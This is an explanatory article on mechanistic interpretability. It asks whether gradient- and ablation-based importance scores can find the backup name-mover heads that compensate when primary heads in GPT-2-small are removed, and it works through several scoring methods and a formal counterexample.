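# Testing whether component-importance scores find the backup units of a neural network

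## Backup units, importance scores and the test by ranking

When part of a neural network stops working, other parts sometimes change their output and make up for much of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair and call the compensating parts backup units. Self-repair makes it harder to learn what a part does, because the usual method is to remove the part and watch the network's output. If a backup compensates, the output barely changes and the removed part looks unimportant. The backup tends to look unimportant too, because it adds little while the original part is working. Researchers have several ways of scoring parts for importance, and they disagree about which of these scores, if any, find the backups.

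Most of the direct evidence comes from one short sentence-completion task in GPT-2-small, where researchers have labelled eight of the model's parts as backups. GPT-2-small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and it is tiny by present standards.

### Attention heads, ablation and scores

GPT-2-small is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a number, called a logit. A higher logit means the model gives that token a higher probability of coming next. Each position in the text has a vector, called the residual stream, which 12 layers read from and add to in turn. Each layer contains a block of ordinary neurons and 12 attention heads, so the model has 144 heads in all.

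An attention head first computes weights over the current and earlier positions, which determine which tokens it attends to. It then takes information from the positions with large weights, transforms it, and adds the resulting vector to the residual stream. Because every head adds its vector to this same sum, one can calculate how much that vector alone raises or lowers a given logit. This is the head's direct effect. A head can also have an indirect effect, because later heads read the residual stream.

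Ablating a head means replacing its output with something that carries no information about the current input, then running the rest of the model as usual. The replacement may be zero, the head's average output over many inputs, or its output on unrelated text. The choice matters because later layers may rely on the head's average output as a constant, and setting the output to zero removes that constant along with the information about the input.

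An importance score is a number for each unit (here, each head) that says how much it matters to some behaviour. The simplest score is the drop in performance after ablating that unit alone. Other scores use the size of the unit's weights or activations, or a gradient, which estimates the effect of an ablation from the slope of the output without performing the ablation. Researchers score units one at a time largely because there are too many combinations to test. GPT-2-small has 144 heads but 487,344 sets of three. They then keep the high scorers as the circuit, the small part of the network that does the job, and set the rest aside. This method assumes that a unit's score reflects its role. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) describe the hope that ablating a head critical to a task should harm the model's performance on that task, but argue that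 self-repair makes ablation an unreliable way to measure a head's importance.

### The name-movers and the heads behind them

The labelled backups come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied a task simple enough to trace from end to end. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of the second clause. The answer margin, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, measures success. Across 100,000 sentences built from templates, the model had an average margin of 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

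A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the one left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that do roughly this. Some detect that "John" has occurred before. A later group uses that signal to steer attention away from "John". The last group, the name-mover heads, attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output.

They found the name-movers by working backwards from the logits. For each head, they swapped in the output it gives on a sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits only by routes that pass through no other head. This identified heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer, then the head within it, both counted from zero). On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. They also copy names in general. Given a name to attend to, each returned that name among its top five tokens in more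 than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, are called negative name-movers because they lower the logit of the name they attend to.

To check that they had missed no copies, Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name-movers together, replacing their outputs with averages. The margin fell by only 5%. When they repeated the search for direct effects in the damaged model, heads that had contributed only slightly before had become the main contributors. They kept the eight that had an effect above 2% and belonged to no other group, and named them backup name-mover heads: 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9. They say the cut-off was arbitrary, and only four of the eight closely resemble ordinary name-movers, so the labels are a rough guide.

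The negative name-movers also helped make up the loss. Once the name-movers were ablated, they pushed less hard against the right answer, and 10.7 even began to favour it. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on this task to the two negative heads. It also reports that while the name-movers are copying a name, backup heads attend to that name less and negative heads attend to it more. Ablating the name-movers undoes both shifts, so the backups copy the name more and the negative heads suppress it less. Both changes help the margin recover.

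Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text after ablating single heads in several model families, including Pythia, which was trained without dropout. The repair was partial and varied greatly between tokens. More recently, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten of Pythia-410M's retrieval heads (heads that fetch information from earlier in the text) one after another. The backups' net response grew as the retrieval heads' contribution declined, while the suppressing heads' opposing effect fell almost to zero. None of this later work provides a list of labelled backups comparable to the one for IOI.

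### Removing one group, then both

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest numbers for the same eleven heads. Gong and colleagues used one sentence template and replaced the output of ablated heads with zero, so their margins differ from those of Wang and colleagues. Their intact model has a margin of 2.57. The three name-movers are the primary set, the units that carry the behaviour in the intact model and whose removal is under study. Gong and colleagues ablated each head alone and added up the drops in margin, then ablated whole groups.

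| Heads removed | Sum of the single-head costs | Cost of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Neither group seems important on its own. Removing either the primaries or the backups reduces the margin by about a ninth. If the groups did unrelated work, removing both should reduce it by about 0.6, but the reduction is 1.30, nearly twice the sum of the single-head effects. Removing a random set of the same size showed no such excess.

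Removing either group of heads first has a small effect because the other group can still compensate for the loss. Removing the primaries first lowers the margin by 0.28, and then removing the backups lowers it by a further 1.02, more than three times the drop from removing the backups from the intact model. In the reverse order, the drops are 0.30 for the backups and 1.00 for the primaries. A score based on ablating single heads in an otherwise intact model measures only the smaller effect, so it underrates both primaries and backups.

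In the intact model, the direct effects of the three primary name-movers add 2.52 to the margin, almost as much as the whole margin, but removing these heads lowers the margin by only 0.28. According to Gong and colleagues' figures, their removal raises the direct effect of the eight backups from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads, which include the negative name-movers, from −0.77 to 0.39. Slightly more than half of the compensation among heads therefore comes from outside the eight labelled as backups. Removing all eleven primaries and backups still leaves a margin of 1.27, about half the original, so a fair amount of the behaviour does not depend on them.

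Backups are easy to leave out of an explanation without noticing. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit with no backup heads or negative heads. With everything outside the circuit ablated, its margin came within 0.1 of the full model's, while their complete circuit of 26 heads came within 0.46. By this measure, the smaller circuit was if anything the better explanation of the intact model. The difference appeared when they removed groups of heads from both the smaller circuit and the full model, and the full model's performance fell far less.

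### Dormant, inert, or busy all along

Removing a unit from the intact model can have an effect near zero for several reasons, so ablation there does not distinguish inert units from dormant ones. Removing an inert unit changes the behaviour little whether or not the primary set is present, though the unit may be useful on other inputs. Removing a dormant unit changes the behaviour little while the primary set is present, but much once that set is gone.

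A unit can also be a duplicate that is active all the time. Wang and colleagues give a toy example in which a model runs two identical circuits side by side and gives the right answer if either of them does. The model still answers correctly when one circuit is removed, but fails when both are. A unit in the second circuit therefore looks dormant if we measure only the effect of removing it. But its output is the same before and after the first circuit is removed, and the only change is that nothing else now does the same job. A truly dormant backup contributes little until the primary set fails, and then its output changes.

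| Type of unit | Own contribution, intact model | Cost of removal, intact model | Cost of removal, primary set gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup | small | small | large |
| Permanent duplicate | large | small | large |
| Inert unit | small for this behaviour | small | small |

Real heads do not fit these types exactly. As a group, the eight backups in GPT-2-small are already active before anything is removed, contributing 0.57 in total, and their contribution roughly triples afterwards. Head 10.6 is closer to the pure type, rising from 0.07 to 0.21.

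### Ranking the candidates

To test a score against labelled backups, one ranks all units outside the primary set from highest to lowest score and checks whether the true backups are near the top. The usual summary is ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of true backups found against the share of other units found as one moves down the list. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen true backup ranks above a randomly chosen other unit. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, about 0.5 for a random one, and below 0.5 when the backups tend to rank below the other units.

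An invented example with five units shows the calculation. Only A and B are true backups. The last column is the fourth column minus the third, and it shows how much more removing each unit harms performance.

| Unit | True backup? | Cost of removal, intact model | Cost of removal, primary set gone | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| B | yes | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| C | no | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
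| D | no | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| E | no | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.02 |

Two backups, A and B, and three other units make six pairs. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the backup has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Sorting the units by how much removing each one harms the intact model gives the order E, B, D, A, C. B ranks above C and D, and A ranks above only C, so the backup ranks higher in three of the six pairs and the AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. With the primary set removed, the order is E, A, B, D, C. Both backups now rank above C and D but below E, so the backup ranks higher in four of the six pairs and the AUC is 0.67. Sorting by the increase in harm between the two conditions puts A and B above all the other units, for an AUC of 1.

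The three columns represent three families of score. An intact-state score uses only the unmodified model or the ablation of one unit in it, a removed-state score uses only the model without its primary set, and a two-state score compares the two conditions. Unit E shows how a removed-state score can mislead, because E matters a great deal in both conditions without being a backup. The example was chosen in a way that favors the two-state score, whose result would no longer be perfect if an ordinary unit's effect happened to grow or a backup's effect did not.

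On GPT-2-small, the same test has 141 candidates, which are all 144 heads except the three primaries. Eight are labelled backups and 133 are not, giving 1,064 pairs. Moving one backup from the bottom of the list to the top would shift the AUC by 0.125, so a result from so few backups is quite uncertain. The AUC also depends only on the order of the whole list. In the example, the removed-state score reaches an AUC of 0.67 even though it ranks the wrong unit first, which would matter to someone inspecting only the top few units.

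### What is in dispute

Researchers disagree about which measurement reveals a backup. If backups leave traces in the intact model, either in what they attend to or in how they vary with the primaries, then a good enough score should find them without removing anything. Gong and colleagues argue that scores taken unit by unit from the intact model can fail in principle, because a perfectly dormant backup and an inert unit can look identical there. They rank heads by growth instead, but their method needs the primary set as input, which is a limitation when nobody knows the circuit.

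That argument is strongest if backups are dormant, which some researchers doubt. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensating units already push against the primary signal in the intact model, with a fixed strength, and that ablation only releases this push. They report that seven of the ten IOI heads their intervention could reach behave this way. Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text, the backup name-movers can be seen moving names without any ablation, so "backup" may describe what these heads do on IOI sentences better than it describes the heads in general.

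Researchers have also not agreed on what would prove that a score has found the backups. A high AUC shows that the score agrees with eight labels. Wang and colleagues assigned those labels by measuring direct effects after removing the name-movers, and some of the competing scores measure nearly the same thing. A more demanding test is to remove the primary set, hold the top-ranked heads at the output they had in the intact model, and see whether the repair disappears. A score can do well on one of these tests and poorly on the other.

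## The case for scoring units in the intact model

Researchers who score units in the intact model usually want to know how that model produces its answer. A backup head contributes almost nothing to the answer "Mary" while the name-movers are working, so a score near zero describes it correctly. The head becomes important only after damage that does not happen in normal use.

Intact-state scores also don't require guessing which components will fail. Removed-state and two-state scores take those components, the primary set, as an input, and a wrong guess spoils the result. Gong and colleagues searched for other trios of heads whose removal does about as much damage as removing the name-movers. With those trios as the primary set, their method ranked the eight labelled backups no better than chance. On a new task, researchers often score units to find the primary set, so they don't yet have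 it to use as an input.

Scoring units in the intact model with gradients also takes far less compute than ablating them one at a time. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda estimated the saving for GPT-2 XL, which is larger than GPT-2-small and has 1,200 heads. Ablating every head separately at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes (runs of the model from input to output). A gradient method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the slope of the output with respect to every activation at once. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the gradient method takes the equivalent of about four forward passes, roughly 30,000 times fewer than ablation.

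The computation saved by scoring units in the intact model matters more when the units are smaller. Gong and colleagues ablated all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B one at a time in three minutes on a single GPU, and their two-state method took six minutes, so the saving is only a convenience for whole heads. For neurons, it determines which tests are possible, because there are far more units to score. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

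Nanda recommends the gradient method as a first screen. Researchers then actually ablate the top-scoring units, which reveals any that scored too high. Units that scored too low are never checked, so Nanda considers missed units a much worse error than false alarms. Backups are a problem for this method because they are units it can miss.

### What each score computes

Let h be the vector that a head adds to the residual stream on some sentence, h′ the vector that replaces it in an ablation, and F the answer margin. The gradient g gives the rate at which F changes with each entry of h.

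The crudest scores ignore F. Weight magnitude is the norm of the unit's weights, the square root of the sum of their squares, and needs no data. Activation norm is the average length of h over a set of inputs. Wanda ("weights and activations"), a pruning method from 2023, multiplies the absolute value of each weight by the norm of its input, |W| × ‖x‖, so a large weight scores low if its input is always close to zero. Wanda scores individual weights, so comparing heads requires summing or averaging the scores within each head.

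The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) treats magnitude scores as a lightweight first pass, because a later layer can cancel a large activation. These scores also do not depend on which name a head favours, so a head with large weights may be a name-mover, a backup or part of something unrelated.

Single ablation measures the effect on the margin directly, as F(h) − F(h′), and needs a forward pass for every unit. The gradient scores estimate the same quantity by treating F as a straight line near h:

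F(h′) ≈ F(h) + g · (h′ − h)

If the replacement is zero, the estimated drop is g · h, the first-order Taylor score. Attribution patching (AtP) usually takes h′ from a second prompt with a different answer. Its score is the absolute value of g · (h′ − h), averaged over pairs of prompts. Taking the absolute value before averaging keeps a head that helps on some prompts and hurts on others from scoring near zero. Nanda found the linear estimate decent for small components such as head outputs and bad for large ones such as the whole residual stream.

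Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores connections instead of units. For the connection from a unit u to a later unit v, it multiplies the change in u's output by g(v), the gradient with respect to v's input. GPT-2-small has 32,491 such connections, so EAP takes much less computation than ablating each one. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) replaces g(v) with its average at several points between the second prompt and the original one.

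| Score | Formula, before taking absolute values | Cost per prompt or pair of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | ‖W‖ | none |
| Activation norm | ‖h‖ | 1 forward pass |
| Wanda | W × ‖x‖, for each weight | 1 forward pass |
| Single ablation | F(h) − F(h′) | 1 forward pass per unit |
| First-order Taylor | g · h | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| AtP | g · (h′ − h) | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP | g(v) · (h′ − h) | 2 forward, 1 backward |
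| EAP-IG | as EAP, with g(v) averaged over K points | about K times EAP, often with K = 5 |
| AtP* | AtP with two corrections | AtP, plus under 2 forward passes and up to 1 backward pass per layer |
| GIM | as EAP, with a modified gradient | 2 forward, 1 backward |

The estimates can be poor even when the ranking is useful. Syed, Rager and Conmy compared EAP scores with the true effects of replacing each connection in a small model that completes Python documentation (*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, 2023). The scores explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects. Yet on two of three tasks with known circuits, EAP identified the circuit's connections better than ACDC, a slower search that actually makes the replacements. Results like this made gradient scores popular, but the known circuits came from people's earlier analyses, so anything those analyses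 missed is also missing from the circuits used to judge EAP.

### Cancellation and the closed gate

Suppose a head directly raises the margin by 1.0, and later heads respond to it in a way that lowers the margin by 0.9. The head's total effect is 0.1, so ablating it lowers the margin by 0.1, and an exact gradient would also give 0.1. This total is correct, but it doesn't show that the head writes most of the answer.

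An inexact gradient makes this worse. If it overstates the indirect effect by a tenth, as −0.99 instead of −0.9, the estimated total is 0.01 instead of 0.1. Kramár and colleagues identify this as one of two common ways AtP misses units that real ablation would find.

Cancellation mainly hides primary units, because other units can offset a large contribution only if a unit makes one. For example, the name-movers in GPT-2-small write the right name to the output, but removing them lowers the margin of 2.57 by only 0.28 because other heads compensate. A dormant backup has no large direct effect to offset, so it scores low for a different reason.

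Gong and colleagues give a small worked example of that reason. Let q be 1 while the primary is present and 0 once it is gone, and let a be the backup's activation, which is 1 normally and 0 if someone ablates the backup. The signal for the right answer is

q + (1 − q) × a

When the primary is present, the factor (1 − q) is zero and the signal is 1 for any value of a, so ablating the backup has no effect and the derivative with respect to a is zero. When the primary is removed, the signal equals a, and ablating the backup removes all of it. An inert unit with an activation of 1 has the same zero ablation effect and zero derivative in the intact model. Gong and colleagues base their formal proof that intact-state scores can fail on this pair of units, the backup and the inert one.

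The same formula's derivative with respect to q is 1 − a, so the primary also gets a derivative of zero when a is 1. That zero is the sum of the +1 that the primary supplies directly and the −1 from shutting off the backup. A method that separates these two routes can recover the +1. This doesn't work for the backup, because its only route to the output has a weight of zero.

Real gates differ from this example in two ways. In GPT-2-small, the gate lies partly inside the backup heads, which McDougall and colleagues found attend less to the name while the name-movers are copying it. This makes the heads' output small, whereas in the example the backup's derivative is small. A gradient score multiplies output by derivative, so it is low in both cases. Real gates also let some of the backup's effect through. If q were 0.9 instead of 1, the backup's derivative would be 0.1. The eight labelled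 backups do contribute something even with the name-movers in place, and the practical case for intact-state scores depends on that contribution being large enough to measure.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

EAP-IG was an early attempt to deal with zero gradients. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) observe that the output can be flat around the original prompt but change a great deal further away. So they blend the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) of the original prompt with those of a corrupted one, compute the gradient at five points along the way, and average the results.

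This can work in the gate example. Suppose the corrupted prompt sets both q and a to 0, and both rise to 1 together as the blend approaches the original. The backup's derivative, 1 − q, then falls steadily from 1 to 0. It averages 0.5 over the whole path, and 0.4 over the five points that Hanna and colleagues use. So EAP-IG can find a perfectly dormant backup, provided the corrupted prompt both turns off the primary and changes the backup's activation. Gong and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only measurements at the original prompt.

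It is doubtful that ordinary corrupted prompts do this. For the IOI task, Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name. The prompt then no longer leads the name-movers to favour "Mary" over "John", but they probably still copy names, and this copying suppresses the backups. The version that Gong and colleagues tested is even less suitable. It scales the head outputs of one layer at a time towards zero and recomputes the other layers normally, so a primary in another layer stays on and the gate stays closed. In their test, it ranked the labelled backups slightly worse than plain AtP did.

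Hanna and colleagues tested their version, EAP-IG, on six tasks in GPT-2-small. They measured faithfulness, the share of its performance the model keeps when everything outside the selected circuit gets its activations from the corrupted prompt. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 connections, while EAP-IG found working circuits with far fewer. On IOI, the averaging helped little. When performance was measured by the name margin, faithfulness levelled off at around 0.6 for both methods' circuits but soon passed 0.8 for circuits chosen by actually replacing each connection.

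These results provide little evidence about backups either way, because a circuit can be faithful without including them. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that they could not show their circuits to be complete. That would require comparing each circuit with the model under further ablations, and they saw no clear way to choose them.

### AtP*: correcting attention and blocking layers

Kramár and colleagues proposed two corrections to AtP and called the result AtP*. The first concerns attention. An attention head scores each position it might attend to by multiplying a query, a vector for the current position, by that position's key. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. When one position already has nearly all the weight, the softmax is almost flat, so the gradient there poorly predicts the effect of large changes.

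For example, if a head's score for one position exceeds the alternative's by 5, that position gets a weight of 0.993. If a second prompt reverses the difference to −5, the weight falls to 0.007. The true change is −0.987, but a linear estimate from the slope at the starting point gives −0.066, which is about fifteen times too small.

The correction computes this step exactly. For queries it works as follows:

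1. Run the second prompt and store its queries.
2. Run the original prompt and store its keys and attention weights.
3. Combine the stored queries with the original keys and compute the new attention weights.
4. Multiply the change in the weights by the gradient of the output with respect to those weights.

Keys need a similar calculation, and the whole correction takes less compute than two forward passes. It does not correct for cancellation or for a gate that the primary holds shut. The replacement query comes from a second prompt on which the primary still works, so it may not resemble the query that a backup would receive after the primary is removed. Gong and colleagues could not include this correction in their comparison because they scored whole head outputs, which come after the softmax.

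GradDrop, the other correction, targets cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's contribution to zero. This removes any indirect effect that runs through the blocked layer from the estimate, so the effects it was cancelling become visible. The method then adds up the absolute values of these estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one, since the pass that blocks the unit's own layer always gives zero.

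In a 12-layer network, the head from the earlier example has a direct effect of 1.0 and an indirect effect through one later layer that the gradient estimates at −0.99. Ten of the GradDrop passes give 0.01, the pass that blocks the later layer gives 1.0, and the pass that blocks the head's own layer gives 0. Their sum, 1.10, divided by 11 is 0.10, ten times the plain AtP estimate. For the backup behind a closed gate, every pass gives zero, so the average is also zero. GradDrop blocks only gradients and doesn't change the activations, so the primary remains in place and the gate never opens.

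Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They replaced nodes one at a time to measure the true effects, then counted how many forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the largest ones. AtP beat every alternative they tried, including replacing random subsets of nodes, and AtP* missed fewer large effects.

On a prompt about which country Barcelona is in, GradDrop recovered the three neurons that AtP had missed most badly. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, while the median ratio among nodes with any direct effect was 0.77. Cancellation between direct and indirect effects would produce such high ratios. The third neuron had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused AtP to miss it, the cancellation must have been between indirect effects.

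GradDrop's advantage shrank when they averaged over many prompts. Cancellation tends to vary between prompts, so a unit missed on one prompt because of cancellation is usually detected on another. For attention on a whole set of prompts, they recommended AtP with only the attention correction. Consistent with this, GradDrop ranked the labelled backups only slightly better than plain AtP in Gong and colleagues' 2026 comparison, which averages over 96 IOI sentences.

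These corrections are limited more by what they estimate than by how accurately they estimate it. Kramár and colleagues judged AtP* by how well it finds the units with the largest effects when replaced one at a time. Replacing a dormant backup alone has an effect close to zero, so even a perfectly accurate AtP* would rank it near the bottom. They mention that later units can compensate for a replaced unit, making its measured effect misleadingly small, and they expect GradDrop to reduce this problem. That helps identify the primary unit, whose work the later units take over, but not the later units themselves.

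The AtP* paper's check for missed units comes closer to addressing the problem. It replaces random subsets of nodes and compares the average result with and without a given node, which puts an upper limit on the effects that AtP* may have missed. This limit assumes that the effects of different nodes roughly add up. If they don't, the estimate shifts by the node's total interaction with other nodes, multiplied by the probability p of including each node in a subset. A backup with no effect alone and an interaction of 1.0 with its primary would show an effect of 0.01 at p = 0.01. A larger p would reveal more of the backup's effect but would also damage much more of the network.

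### GIM: gradients for joint changes

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer correction, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM). GIM is meant to estimate the effect of changing several interacting parts together, rather than one unit alone, so that redundant parts no longer mask one another's importance. It makes three changes to the backward pass.

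One change deals with redundancy inside a single attention head. Suppose that a head gives weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 to three positions, and that the first two carry the same information. Lowering the first position's score moves most of its weight to the second, and the output hardly changes. Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient becomes small in such cases. The slope for position j is

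s(j) × Σ s(k) × (g(j) − g(k))

where the sum runs over the other positions k, s is a position's weight, and g is the effect of that weight on the output. If two positions carry the same information, g(j) − g(k) is zero and their term disappears. Only the third position, with its weight of 0.02, still counts.

GIM recomputes the weights during the backward pass with a softmax temperature of 2, which flattens them. The weights in the example become roughly 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the product of the first and third rises from 0.010 to 0.042, so more of the gradient passes through. Edin and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 instances per input depending on the model and dataset.

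GIM also changes how the gradient handles layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. When a unit's contribution disappears, the rescaling enlarges the other units' contributions, which offsets part of the loss. GIM leaves this offset out of the gradient by treating the scaling factor as a constant in the backward pass. The last change corrects double counting. If a query and a key both depend on the same input, the ordinary gradient counts that input's effect twice, once through each. For example, with an input of 3 and weights of 4 and 5, the query is 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180. Setting the input to zero would therefore lower the product by 180, but the gradient estimates a drop of 360. GIM divides this estimate by two, which gives the correct value.

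Edin and colleagues tested GIM on 11 combinations of model and task from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One of the benchmark's measures, the circuit performance ratio, is the share of the full model's performance that the selected circuits keep, over a range of circuit sizes. It can exceed 1, because leaving out units that oppose the answer improves performance. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best form of EAP-IG, 0.93 for EAP and 0.27 for a random choice. For GPT-2-small on IOI, GIM scored 2.24, close to the 2.30 from actually replacing each connection. On a second measure, which rewards circuits for matching the full model instead of outperforming it, GIM and EAP-IG were about equal.

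This is a real advance over the gradient scores of 2023 and 2024, but most of the improvement may have little to do with redundancy. Edin and colleagues removed each change in turn and evaluated the method on a related test. The test measures how far a prediction falls after the highest-scoring input tokens are deleted. For Gemma-2 2B on yes-or-no questions, the full method scored 0.59. The score fell to 0.53 without the flattened softmax, 0.37 without the fixed normalisation, and 0.09 without the correction for double counting.

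GIM addresses cancellation, one of the two failures. Lost attention weight that reappears at another position and rescaling after normalisation both offset a unit's effect, and GIM removes both from the gradient. However, its flattened softmax handles redundancy between positions within one head, whereas backup heads are redundant with other heads. Flattening may help a little with a leaky gate, since it also raises the gradient at positions that a head almost ignores, and a backup head almost ignores the name. Edin and colleagues did not test GIM on labelled backups. A high performance ratio would not show whether GIM finds them, because a dormant backup adds little to a circuit that already contains its primaries.

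The best result for measuring backups in the intact model comes from a score that doesn't use gradients. Gong and colleagues recorded the size of each head's output on each sentence and ranked the heads by how closely it rose and fell with the size of the name-movers' outputs. This co-activation score found the labelled backups almost as well as their own two-state method, and it required no ablation. So the intact model contains a usable trace of these backups, at least on this task. But the score needs a list of the name-movers, so it loses the advantage of not having to specify in advance what might fail.

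## The case for scoring units after the primary set is removed

A researcher who has to list the name-movers anyway can remove them and measure how much each remaining head matters in the damaged model, instead of only checking which heads vary with them. The argument for this is that a unit's importance depends on which other units are present.

Biologists reached a similar view earlier. Destroying one neuron or deleting one gene often changes little, and Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, list duplicate genes, alternative pathways and overlapping functions as possible reasons. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, had already concluded that even simple neuronal systems require experiments that damage several parts at once.

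### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues call their two-state score conditional co-ablation, or CoAx. For a candidate unit u and a primary set S, it is

CoAx(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present

The effect of a unit u is the change in the logits when u is ablated. With the primary set S present, this is the difference between the intact model and the model missing u. With S removed, it is the difference between the model missing S and the model missing both S and u.

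Each effect is a list of 50,257 numbers, one for every token in GPT-2's vocabulary, so the method needs a way to turn the list into a single size. Let v(i) be the change in the logit of token i, and p(i) the probability that the intact model gives that token. Then

size(v) = Σ p(i) × (v(i) − m)², where m = Σ p(i) × v(i)

This is the variance of the logit change, with each token weighted by its probability. CoAx averages it over the test sentences. Subtracting m removes any shift shared by all tokens, since such a shift does not affect the probabilities. The weights make a change to a likely token count for more than the same change to a very unlikely one.

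Gong and colleagues call the size Fisher-weighted, after the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a probability distribution is to small changes in its parameters. When the logit change is small, half of size(v) approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Ablations often change the logits too much for that approximation to hold, so CoAx uses the size only as a common scale. It takes p from the intact model in both conditions so that their sizes are comparable.

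The whole calculation has five steps:

1. Run the intact model on the test sentences and store its logits and probabilities.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and compute the size of its effect.
3. Ablate the whole primary set together and store the logits.
4. Keep the primary set ablated, ablate each candidate in turn, and compute the size of the further change.
5. Subtract the size in step 2 from the size in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

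This method takes two forward passes per candidate plus one for step 3, not counting the intact run, and it needs no backward pass. The 141 candidates in GPT-2-small need 283 passes, compared with 141 for single ablation. Scoring them on 48 sentences took less than six seconds on one GPU. A researcher who later enlarges the primary set can reuse the results of step 2.

CoAx calculates its scores without using the right answer. It therefore needs no task labels, but it also gives a high score to a unit whose effect grows in a harmful direction.

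### A network in which some scores must fail

The gate example showed a backup and an inert unit with the same activation, the same derivative and the same single-ablation effect. The full proof applies the gate to a list of logits:

logits = base + [q + (1 − q) × a] × w

As before, q is 1 when the primary is present and 0 when it is removed, and a is the backup's activation. The list w holds the logit changes that favour the answer. The inert unit does not appear in the formula. In this example, the vocabulary has two tokens, with base = (0, 0) and w = (2, 0).

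| Units removed | Logits | Probability of the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | 0.88 |
| Backup | (2, 0) | 0.88 |
| Inert unit | (2, 0) | 0.88 |
| Primary | (2, 0) | 0.88 |
| Primary and inert unit | (2, 0) | 0.88 |
| Primary and backup | (0, 0) | 0.50 |

Only the last row differs. While the primary is present, ablating the backup has an effect of (0, 0), of size 0. After the primary is removed, the effect is (2, 0). Its weighted mean is 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, so the centred changes are 0.24 and −1.76, and the size is 0.88 × 0.24² + 0.12 × 1.76², or about 0.42. The backup's CoAx score is therefore 0.42. The inert unit has no effect in either condition and scores 0.

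The approximation to KL divergence is also rough when the change is large. In this example it gives 0.21 (half of 0.42), while the true divergence between the two distributions is 0.33.

The proof covers every score computed from three kinds of information about a unit in the intact model: its activations, the derivatives of the output with respect to it, and the effect of ablating it alone. All three are identical for the backup and the inert unit, so every such score must be the same for both. Using more test sentences or a more accurate gradient cannot distinguish them. The proof also applies to backups that are active in the intact model. The first version of the paper assumed that a pure backup has zero activation there, but in the revised proof its activation is 1 and only its effect is zero.

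The proof leaves out what a head attends to and how its activity correlates with that of other units. Both are very useful for finding the eight labelled backups in GPT-2-small. Ranking heads by how much they attend to the correct name gives an AUC of 0.96, and ranking them by co-activation with the name-movers gives 0.93.

Even in the toy network, a second derivative at the intact state, taken with respect to the candidate and the primary together, can distinguish the backup from the inert unit without removing anything. The derivative of the logits with respect to a is (1 − q) × w, which grows when q decreases slightly, whereas the inert unit's derivative stays at zero. The proof does not cover the second derivative because that derivative describes a pair of units. In a real network it would be a local estimate and, like other gradients, less reliable for large changes.

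The proof also shows only that these scores can fail, by constructing one network in which they do. Real backups are only partly dormant, so we need experiments to measure how badly the scores do on them.

### What the growth in an effect consists of

Two units interact when ablating both has a different effect from the sum of ablating each alone. Write D for the change in the logits from ablating the listed units together. The interaction between a primary s and a candidate u is

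I(s, u) = D(s, u) − D(s) − D(u)

After s is ablated, ablating u changes the logits by D(s, u) − D(s), which equals D(u) + I(s, u). With a single primary, ablating it therefore changes u's effect by exactly the interaction between the two. In the gate example, ablating either the primary or the backup alone changes nothing, but ablating both changes the logits by w, so the interaction is w.

With two primaries, s and t, the change in u's effect has three parts:

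I(s, u) + I(t, u) + I(s, t, u)

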